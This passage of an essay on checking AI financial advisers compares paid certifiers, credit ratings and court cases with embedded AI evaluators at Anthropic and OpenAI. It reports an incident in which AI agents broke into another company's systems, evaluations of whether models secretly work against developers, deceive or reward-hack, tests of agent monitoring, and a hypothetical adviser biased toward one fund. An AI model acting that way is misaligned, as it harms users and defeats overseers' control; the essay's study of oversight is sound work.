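TRUSTe's better argument was that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy. The seal meant that a site followed its own published privacy policy and gave users a choice about their data. A site that said it would share email addresses could share them and still qualify. Edelman, who disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, thought users read the seal as a sign of good business practice in general. TRUSTe and Edelman could both be right. An AI adviser could likewise be accurately certified as disclosing its sponsors and still favour one fund provider, and a saver might take the certificate to mean that the advice was impartial.

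Later evidence against TRUSTe, independent of SiteAdvisor's measure, came from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection regulator. The FTC alleged that between 2006 and 2013 TRUSTe skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised. The FTC (2015) settled the case with an order that banned TRUSTe from misrepresenting how it certifies companies. TRUSTe said the missed reviews were less than 10% of the total, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn. But visitors to a certified site saw the same seal whether or not TRUSTe had done the annual review.

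A stricter certifier, BBBOnLine, had better results. It required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory complaints record there, and meet about three dozen privacy rules. Only 3 of the 287 sites with its seal (1%) were untrustworthy. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because if sites with the seal had been no better than others, there would still have been about a 7% chance of finding three or fewer untrustworthy ones. Strictness also made the seal slow to obtain. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applicants, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

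### Credit ratings before the 2008 crisis

Professional investors have also relied on paid checkers. Credit rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay, with AAA as the top grade. The largest agencies charge the companies whose bonds they rate. In 2006 and 2007 they gave AAA grades to many securities built from US mortgages. More than 90% of those grades later fell to junk, the label for risky debt, according to *Senate Investigations Subcommittee Releases Levin-Coburn Report On the Financial Crisis* (2011). An agency could earn as much as $750,000 for a single rating. The investigators found emails in which agency staff discussed delaying tougher criteria to protect market share.

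The collapse doesn't prove that fees caused the bad ratings, since the agencies also used poor models and house prices fell sharply. Clearer evidence comes from 1974, when Standard & Poor's switched from charging investors to charging issuers, as Moody's had done since 1970. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Before the switch, Moody's gave the higher ratings. Afterwards, Standard & Poor's ratings rose until the difference disappeared, and they rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better grade.

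This comes closer than the Gujarat experiment to isolating the effect of who pays. The average increase was about a fifth of one rating category, too small for an investor looking at one bond to notice, and it lowered the issuer's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points.

Who chooses the checker also matters. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) found that mortgage-related securities with only one rating were more likely to be downgraded later, which is consistent with issuers shopping around and publishing only the most favorable rating. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* sets out a case for letting issuers pay, which is that a contract with the issuer should help the agency obtain information that isn't public. AI companies could likewise pay auditors and give them access to non-public information.

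Investors can partly protect themselves if they can compare a rating with something else. Badoer, Demiroglu and James (2019), in *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice*, show that investors demand higher interest when a rating paid for by the issuer is more favorable than one paid for by investors. Yet the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that major firms and investors had "blindly relied" on rating agencies. If professionals with billions at stake did that, a saver is unlikely to question an audit report on her chatbot.

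### What later reforms of ratings achieved

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US reform after the financial crisis, did little to change who pays the credit rating agencies (Insurance Journal, 2011). Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings*, found no evidence that it made corporate bond ratings more accurate. The agencies gave lower grades and more false warnings, apparently to protect their reputations. Investors seem to have learned less from the ratings after the law passed. Downgrades lowered bond prices by an average of 1.02% before the law and 0.65% afterwards (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, 2014). AI auditors under similar pressure to protect their reputations might flag every adviser for something, which would give savers little useful information.

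In *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings*, Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam found that, by their measures, ratings became more informative after the law, except for highly complex assets. The two studies reached different conclusions about the law's general effect, but neither gives much reason to expect that such a law would improve checks on something as complex as an AI model.

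The old worry has returned with private credit (lending by institutions other than banks). In Insurance Journal's *Private Credit Ratings Face Fresh Scrutiny From Global Watchdogs* (2025), the chairman of the bank UBS warns of "ratings arbitrage" among insurers. Insurance Business' *KBRA disputes findings of Columbia private-credit risk paper* reports that the association of US insurance regulators has been able to challenge these ratings since January 2026. This power resembles Gujarat's back-checks more closely than anything in the Dodd-Frank studies does, but it is too recent to judge.

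### What carries over to AI advisers

Gujarat's method would suit a fault that auditors can count, such as the adviser's bias towards one fund. A second auditor could ask the same adviser the same questions, and a regulator could pay the first auditor based on how closely the two counts matched.

The second count would have to follow quickly. A textile plant changes little in ten days, but an AI company may change its model in that time, which could make an honest auditor look dishonest. The questions should also come from ordinary accounts, so that the company can't recognize the audit. Gujarat's plants knew when their auditor was coming and could run their cleaning equipment that day, which is why the back-checks were unannounced.

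Pollution is also easier to audit because everyone accepts the instrument and the limit. The law allowed 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre of boiler smoke, and a second inspector could repeat the measurement. There is no agreed instrument for measuring undue influence on a person's beliefs. Experimenters can measure how far a message changes people's views on average, as Gallegos and colleagues did with policy messages, but sound arguments also change people's views, and no law limits how large that change may be.

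The saver's planned retirement age rose from 60 to 68 while she used her adviser. One auditor might report that the adviser had helped her think realistically, and another that it had talked her out of what she wanted. No one can measure what she would have come to want without the advice. Like TRUSTe and SiteAdvisor, each auditor could say that the other had measured the wrong thing.

An auditor who softened such a finding to please the AI company would have little to fear from a second inspection, and a regulator would have no true reading to base a bonus on. That leaves two of Gujarat's four changes, random assignment and central payment, and the experiment could not show how much they achieve without the others.

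## What evaluators inside AI companies can see and report

AI companies choose their own evaluators, who are not assigned at random or paid from a central fund as pollution auditors in Gujarat were. In late 2026, however, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside evaluators work on their premises, with access to unreleased models, training records and some staff. They can see far more of an AI adviser than its users can, but most are looking for dangers other than biased advice.

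The arrangements followed a security incident in July, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. The first step of his plan was to place evaluators inside AI companies, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to its internal systems too.

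### METR at Anthropic

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access to its internal systems, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague.

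Evaluators still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak, because evaluators may also work for other AI companies. For the bias in retirement advice, the ban on customer data matters more, because an evaluator who can't read savers' conversations can't count which funds the adviser recommended to them. The ban does protect people who have told a chatbot about their debts or their divorce. METR could send the adviser thousands of invented questions instead of reading real conversations, but real savers may differ from the invented ones in ways that affect the advice.

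Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories set in advance, and METR may say publicly that a redaction goes too far as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted. These terms are much better than those METR accepted from OpenAI a few months earlier. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post about the results.

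Anthropic gives other evaluators less freedom than METR. It is developing three tiers of access, and only METR is in the top one. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier will get more information than those in the lowest and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, on model evaluations and on tests of whether models behave as intended.

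Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Anthropic chose METR, whereas a bank can't choose its examiners. The regulator that sends the examiners can also order the bank to change, while METR can only publish its findings.

### METR's November findings and Anthropic's redactions

METR's work on the speed of AI research at Anthropic shows that an evaluator can learn a lot from inside a company, but little of it may reach the public. From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined how much AI was speeding up the development of new AI. If the effect became large enough, models might suddenly gain dangerous abilities before anyone had prepared for them.

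METR published its conclusions on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or roughly two years' progress in one. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI's help with research.

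This result required access to unreleased models. As thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate. The scores of internal models rule that out.

Other, weaker evidence came from Anthropic's employees, who estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. People are poor judges of this. In May METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a similar staff survey in its February risk report. METR objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. It judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about risk.

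Readers can't check much of the November analysis, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's own team disagreed on some points. One redacted passage dealt with obstacles that might slow progress, so the public knows that METR saw no significant obstacle but not how thoroughly it looked.

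Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

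That is a serious argument, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, as McCandlish acknowledged. An outsider can't tell which of the two reasons explains a particular redaction. METR reduced the problem by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where they are taking its word.

Anthropic would find it harder to justify redactions of this kind in a report on financial advice, because a table of how often an adviser recommended each fund would hardly help a competitor build a better model. The company might still want to hide the cause of a bias, such as confidential training data, but savers could use the table without knowing the cause.

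METR did this work under an agreement that predates the October one, so the work doesn't show how narrow the new redactions will be in practice. The first report from the six embedded employees will be a better test.

On the same day, METR published a review of Anthropic's public statements about automated research in its August risk report. METR concluded that the company had understated the acceleration. As in the Schwab case, no customer could have compared those statements with the company's internal evidence.

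Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI progress. METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that, from her reading of the November report, the company seemed to have crossed it already. On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. METR may not have caused the statement, because McCandlish had already promised an analysis of where the company stood against its policy. But an evaluator's published disagreement makes it more awkward for a company to leave such a question open.

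### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They have different tasks and different terms.

*Apollo Research* will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. The team will assess four claims: that training didn't encourage such behaviour, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it inside the company, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

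METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI admits that this project is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. A second METR project, on OpenAI's systems for monitoring its models, still depends on agreement about its scope.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly). OpenAI and Transluce plan a longer assessment in early 2027.

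Goodfire, the interpretability company where Nick Cammarata works, will examine models' internal activity during training. It will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers but also plans to publish some findings.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | A risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval |
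| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Redactions, and restrictions on using what staff say |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Redactions, and no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal activity during training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

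According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo has agreed that OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. A stricter rule covers conversations with staff. If an employee tells Apollo that OpenAI skipped a safety test, Apollo can publish that only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule on staff conversations protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company a say over the evidence most likely to embarrass it.

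Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on each request for further access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public will learn nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This limit matters less to the saver than to people worried about loss of control, because her adviser is a released model.

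OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, which is one of seven principles it set out for outside assessors in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This is standard practice for security flaws, since early publication would help attackers. But when the fault is biased advice, people keep moving money based on that advice during the delay.

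### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Critics argue that these terms give evaluators much less access than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must inform the company before discussing anything of substance. Von Arx thinks open conversations matter because employees can tell evaluators what the evaluators are missing.

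Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and gives each assessor different terms. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

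Both descriptions can be accurate, because access to a sensitive model is valuable even without access to Slack. But the critics are right that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The newsletter thezvi takes a sensible middle position, welcoming the agreements as voluntary but denying that they fulfil the pledge. It adds that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An auditor with that task could check, for example, whether the company keeps its word that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers.

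Before the November announcement, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with an outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. According to thezvi, the stated reason was some form of inappropriate information sharing during an outside safety collaboration. The three saw the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside investigators. He wrote that embedded auditing will work only if auditors really get an employee's access and aren't just hired to do a specific job. Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled seeing auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week. He asked colleagues why these negotiations were happening when Altman had already made a public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

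An outsider can't judge whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what the researchers shared and what they were allowed to share. A company is entitled to protect its secrets, even from evaluators it has invited in. But fair or not, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious with evaluators, and an evaluator who can't read internal messages depends heavily on what employees are willing to say.

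### Funding, time and help from AI

The history of credit ratings suggests that who pays an auditor can affect what it reports. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot at OpenAI, and OpenAI is covering only computing costs, equipment and workspace.

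Taking payment is common, however. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI said that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in credits for using its models, and that some decline. It never makes payment depend on the results. Assessors therefore can't earn more from an assessment by reporting favourable results, but they may still want to please the company so that it hires them again.

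Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires, among other things, that evaluators not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is hard to achieve. METR takes no fee, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models, and much of its work would be impossible without this support. A company that disliked a report could give METR less access or free use next time.

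Goodfire is the hardest evaluator to consider independent. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. To thezvi, its work at OpenAI looks much like contract work. The research may still make models safer, but a saver would have little reason to treat Goodfire's approval as an independent auditor's.

Even an independent evaluator with good access may not have time to understand what they see. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit, Ryan Greenblatt, investigated the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI gave them two days on site, later extended to six. There was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' results often lacked important details or were wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

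Evaluators have done better on narrower tasks. In 2026 METR spent three weeks testing a system that monitors AI agents inside Anthropic, and three weeks doing the same at OpenAI with help from Redwood Research, a safety organisation. Knowing what kind of fault to look for helped the testers find several new weaknesses each time.

Companies sometimes act on what evaluators tell them. Before OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss, it asked outsiders to review how it had estimated the harm someone could do by retraining the model. It changed the procedure in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. An auditor of financial advice could ask a company to publish the same kind of reply, so that savers would know whether it had corrected a bias or had chosen not to.

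### Levels of assurance

A saver who reads that "independent experts assessed this AI" can't tell whether the assessment took six days or a year, or whether the company chose what the experts saw. A January 2026 proposal for four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, is meant to make these differences visible. It defines frontier AI auditing, the auditing of the most advanced developers, as rigorous third-party checking with deep, secure access to non-public information. Auditors would test a company's claims about safety and security and compare its systems and practices with relevant standards.

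The lowest level of auditing is a time-limited examination of a system, and the highest is continuous checking that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. Transluce's six-week pilot is nearer the lowest level. METR's role at Anthropic is more continuous, but it still depends on the company's goodwill because METR can't compel anyone to hand over documents.

The saver would learn more from a published level than from a pass alone. But users could misread the level, as they misread TRUSTe's seal. For example, an adviser might have earned a high level only for its security against hackers.

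### What the law requires

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of pledges by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic says it promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI says it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls, in a post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Under either description, a company could choose both the evaluator and the question to be investigated.

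California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they use outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to hire any. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through such means as weapons, cyberattacks or a model that escapes control. The lean in the earlier example cost savers $1.2 billion, which exceeds the financial threshold, but the act would not cover it because no single incident caused that loss.

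The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic" risks. A voluntary code of practice from 2025, which companies can follow to show that they comply, calls for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. It lists harmful manipulation among the risks to examine, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's duties under both the Californian and European laws and uses "systemic" for both sets of risks.

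The Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring an audit of an AI adviser. Very large platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result, and the same firm can't audit a service for more than ten years in a row. The company must publish the report, though it may remove confidential information, and must respond to the auditor's recommendations. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet these duties for ChatGPT, so the first audit is still to come.

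These audits check whether a company has met its duties under the act, which include assessing risks to consumer protection and to users' physical and mental well-being. An auditor could therefore ask whether OpenAI had considered biased financial advice as a risk to consumers, but would not necessarily count recommendations itself. The company still chooses and pays the auditor, as Gujarat's plants did under the old system.

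### How much of this work concerns advice

Evaluators have so far done very little work on how AI models influence ordinary users. METR's list of updates has 14 entries from January to early November 2026. They cover automated research, sabotage, the monitoring of AI agents, the Hugging Face break-in, tests of new models, and METR's own funding and security. None is about what models advise people to believe or do. OpenAI's 2025 account of its outside testing lists biological and cyber risks, AI self-improvement and scheming as the main subjects. For mental health and user well-being, the company relies on advisory groups, which give guidance but don't audit anything.

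The priority is understandable, because an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could do far more damage than one that recommended a slightly expensive index fund, and few organisations have the skills to investigate either. Some of the work may also help users indirectly. If Apollo finds that OpenAI can detect a model's hidden reasoning, the same methods might reveal that an adviser was hiding a preference. They would be less useful for detecting a preference that the model had absorbed from its training data and never reasoned about.

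Transluce's pilot is the most relevant to the saver because it covers tests for manipulation and deception. But Transluce will judge how good OpenAI's tests are, and it can run only some tests of its own. It might report that OpenAI's tests cover flattery well and commercial bias badly. That would be a useful warning, but it wouldn't show whether ChatGPT favours a particular fund.

### What a user can find out or complain about

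Evaluators can raise their own complaints. METR can publicly dispute a redaction by Anthropic. Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or go directly to the committee. The protocols that OpenAI lists for its assessors cover matters such as scope, security, disputes, conversations with employees and publication. These all concern the company and its evaluators, and the protocols include no process for a user who suspects that the adviser misled her.

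The law offers her slightly more. California's act lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to a state office, but a poor choice of pension fund doesn't count as one. Under the Digital Services Act, a user in the EU, or an organisation acting for her, can complain to a national regulator that a company has broken the act. She would have little reason to suspect a breach from a single recommendation, but a consumer organisation that had tested the adviser thousands of times would be much better placed to complain.

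Evaluators could give such an organisation the evidence it needs, if somebody asked them to look. Suppose Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed a bias towards one provider in a released model. It could publish the finding after OpenAI reviewed the report for confidential information, and a journalist might write about it. The saver might then read that the adviser she used had recommended one fund too often, and compare her fund's charges with those of others. If she missed the article, Transluce could not contact her, because it would not know who had asked about retirement. OpenAI could find the affected conversations in its records, but the terms Transluce has published don't oblige OpenAI to notify the people who took the advice.

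## Court rulings and cases in which experts checked a system for others

METR and Transluce see only what AI companies agree to show them, but a court can order a company to explain itself, appoint its own expert, or stop a government from using a machine. The cases most relevant to the saver concern voting machines, credit scores, forensic software and welfare debts. In all of them, people were subject to the output of a system they could not examine themselves.

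### Voting machines that only experts could check

In Germany's 2005 federal election, about two million people voted on computers made by the Dutch company Nedap. A voter pressed keys on a panel that looked like a ballot paper, and a small display showed her choices. The machine stored the votes on an electronic module, added them up when voting ended, and could print the totals. It kept no separate record of individual votes.

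Germany's national metrology institute tested samples of Nedap's voting machines, and the interior ministry approved the design. Nedap had to declare that every machine matched the tested sample, and seals protected the software. But the ministry would not show the public the test reports, citing Nedap's company secrets.

Two citizens challenged the use of voting machines. In March 2009 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2009) ruled that their use had been unconstitutional, because citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting "reliably and without special expert knowledge". The court derived this rule from the constitution's commitments to democracy, the republic and the rule of law. It held that monitoring elections is also the people's task, because elections transfer power from the people to parliament.

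Official testing could not make up for the missing check, because only specialists can judge a technical test and it takes place long before anyone votes. For the same reasons, the court thought that publishing test reports or even the source code would help little. The court also worried that one faulty or manipulated program can affect every machine that runs it, whereas rigging a paper election takes a lot of effort and carries a high risk of discovery.

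The printed totals were not enough either, because they let officials confirm that the machine had processed as many votes as there were voters, but not that it had credited each vote to the right party. Rereading the storage module would only recount electronic records that nobody had been able to check.

The court had no objection to voting computers that leave a separate record. A machine could print each vote for the voter to inspect before she casts it, then keep the paper for a recount, or she could mark a paper ballot that a scanner reads. The court left open whether other methods would also be acceptable.

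With a paper record, voters don't need to know anything about the software. Even if the program were secret, badly written or fraudulent, a hand count would still give the right result as long as voters had checked their papers and people had guarded the boxes. So the court required a check that works whether or not anyone understands the machine.

A voter still relies on other people for most of this check. Suppose machines in 100 polling stations produce totals, ten of which are false. A voter who watches a hand count at one randomly chosen station has a 10% chance of finding a false total. If volunteers count the papers at 20 such stations, they have about a 90% chance of finding at least one. The volunteers have no expertise that the voter lacks, and she could join them next time. Her dependence on an AI auditor is different, because she could not repeat most of its work even if she had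 the time.

### Exceptions, and why elections may be special

The court accepted that the public can't watch everything. It allowed postal voting, which takes place out of sight, because it lets more people take part, and it allowed officials to do some preparatory work in private. It saw no conflict between the secret ballot and public checking, since people can count papers without knowing who marked them. It did not accept quicker results or fewer accidental errors as reasons to give up public checking. Germany already had preliminary results within hours when people counted by hand.

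Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled against the voting computers used in the 2005 Bundestag election but did not order a new election. According to its *Use of voting computers in 2005 Bundestag election unconstitutional* (2009), there was no sign that any machine had malfunctioned or that anyone could have manipulated one, and keeping the elected parliament in place mattered more than the error. The machines may therefore have counted every vote correctly, and an auditor who checked only accuracy would have had no objection to them.

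Elections may justify such strictness in a way that advice doesn't. An election result binds everyone, including the losing side's voters, who need a reason to accept it that doesn't depend on trusting the government that approved the machines. A saver's choice of fund binds nobody else, and she can ignore the adviser. Election officials can also check whether each vote counted for the party it was cast for, whereas no paper record could show that "retire at 68" was the right advice.

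The court's concern about scale applies more directly to AI advice, because one model may advise millions of people and a single bias can reach all of them. That is a good reason to want a check users can make themselves, even if no constitution requires one.

### A refused phone contract

The EU's highest court took a different approach in a case about a credit score. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a €10-a-month contract after the credit assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet automatically rated her a poor risk. She asked how the firm had rated her, and it said that further details were a trade secret. In 2019 an Austrian court found that the firm had broken EU data protection law by not giving her a meaningful explanation. The authority responsible for enforcing that decision refused to do so, although the firm had told her nothing new.

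CK went back to court, and the judges appointed an expert to work out what information she needed. The expert listed her personal data, the formula, and the value she had received for each factor. The list also included scores that the firm had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify the explanation. She had reason to check it, because the information the firm had given her suggested that her credit was very good, yet its actual profile of her had led to the refusal. She could see without any mathematics that something was wrong, but she needed someone with access to the firm's calculations to find out what had happened.

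In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a person in CK's position has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm actually applied. She must be able to understand which of her data it used, so that she can give her view and contest the decision. Neither a formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not follow either. It could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

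If a firm claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The judges held that EU law doesn't allow Austria's rule, which normally denied access when a trade secret was at stake.

The ruling therefore gives the individual a plain account, as Vredenburgh recommends, and has an official examine the secrets, much as Lazar's representatives would. Unlike the German voter, CK has to trust that official's judgement about anything she isn't allowed to see. But she keeps a claim of her own, which the official can't dismiss just because the firm has a secret. However, more than five years passed between the Austrian decision in her favour and the EU ruling, and the case then had to return to Vienna.

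The saver could not use this right against her adviser, because it covers only automated decisions and she makes this one herself. Even if it did apply, it might not expose the adviser's lean towards one provider. The company could tell her which fund the adviser would have recommended if she were ten years older or had half the savings, but those answers would not show the lean if the adviser favours the same provider whatever the customer's age or wealth. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (Mansi, Karusala and Riedl, 2025) also cites research in which judges did not find this kind of explanation intuitive.

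Checking whether the explanation was true would also be harder. An expert with CK's data and the formula can recalculate her score. But in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the bioethicist Peter Douglas points out that methods for explaining complex models, including large language models, give only approximations, which become less reliable as models grow more complex. He would limit fully automated decisions to models whose reasoning people can trace. The same limit on advice would rule out today's chatbots. Because people can't trace their reasoning, an authority examining an AI adviser would have to test what it does as well as read the company's account of it.

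### Public defenders who need experts of their own

US public defenders, who represent people too poor to pay for a lawyer, often have to challenge software on behalf of their clients. For *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024), Angela Jin and Niloufar Salehi interviewed 17 people about this work between December 2022 and August 2023. Thirteen were public defenders. The other four, who supported defenders, were technologists, a scientist and a technology law expert. The interviews covered facial recognition, gunshot detectors, and programs that interpret mixed DNA samples.

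Sometimes the defenders didn't know there was any software to challenge. Several believed that police hid their use of facial recognition. The police could find a suspect with the software, show his photo to a witness along with five others, and present only the witness's identification in court. One defender had asked judges to examine the software in such cases, but most refused because the prosecution wasn't using the software's output as evidence.

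Defenders who did know about the software often couldn't get the documents they needed. One interviewee asked a company for its bug reports and learned that there were none. Another said police only had to save a screenshot of the first eight of about 200 facial recognition results. Companies withheld source code as a trade secret. One company's confidentiality agreement, read strictly, would have stopped an expert from telling the court about a fault without the company's consent.

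Some defenders wanted to run the DNA software again with different assumptions. Such programs compare two explanations of a sample:

likelihood ratio = P(DNA evidence, given one explanation) ÷ P(DNA evidence, given the other)

The ratio can change a great deal depending on which two explanations are compared. The prosecution might compare the defendant with an unrelated stranger, while the defence might want to assume that one of the contributors is the defendant's sibling. Laboratories typically ran only the prosecution's version. If a defender asked for another, some laboratories told the prosecutor, which revealed the defence's strategy. An expert can repeat the calculation with new inputs without seeing the source code, but needs access to the program and must know which inputs to try.

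All the public defenders in the study considered expert witnesses crucial, but many people with the right knowledge worked for the software companies or the government, and independent experts already had too many cases. Some offices relied on lawyers who could help their colleagues and the technical staff understand each other. The client therefore depended on a lawyer, who depended on an expert, who depended on a company's willingness to provide access. Mansi and colleagues draw on the study when they warn that legal representatives may be unable to audit an AI system or understand an audit's raw data.

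The lawyers still gave their clients the power to press a challenge in court, which an expert alone could not. Several interviewees said that when they were close to examining the software properly, the prosecution or the company withdrew the evidence, or the prosecution offered a better plea deal. This helped the client, but nobody found out whether the software was reliable, so the next defender had to start again. An AI company could likewise refund one saver who had a good lawyer and keep giving everyone else the same biased advice.

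Jin and Salehi did not interview judges, prosecutors, laboratories or developers, who might describe these disputes differently, and 17 interviews can't show how common each obstacle is. A lack of money also caused some of the trouble. In a national survey they cite, nearly three-quarters of county public defender offices had more cases than the recommended maximum. Better-funded offices could hire their own experts, and one defender described the difference as "night and day". A free advocate for people who take AI advice would also need funding for experts.

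### Robodebt and the experts who already knew

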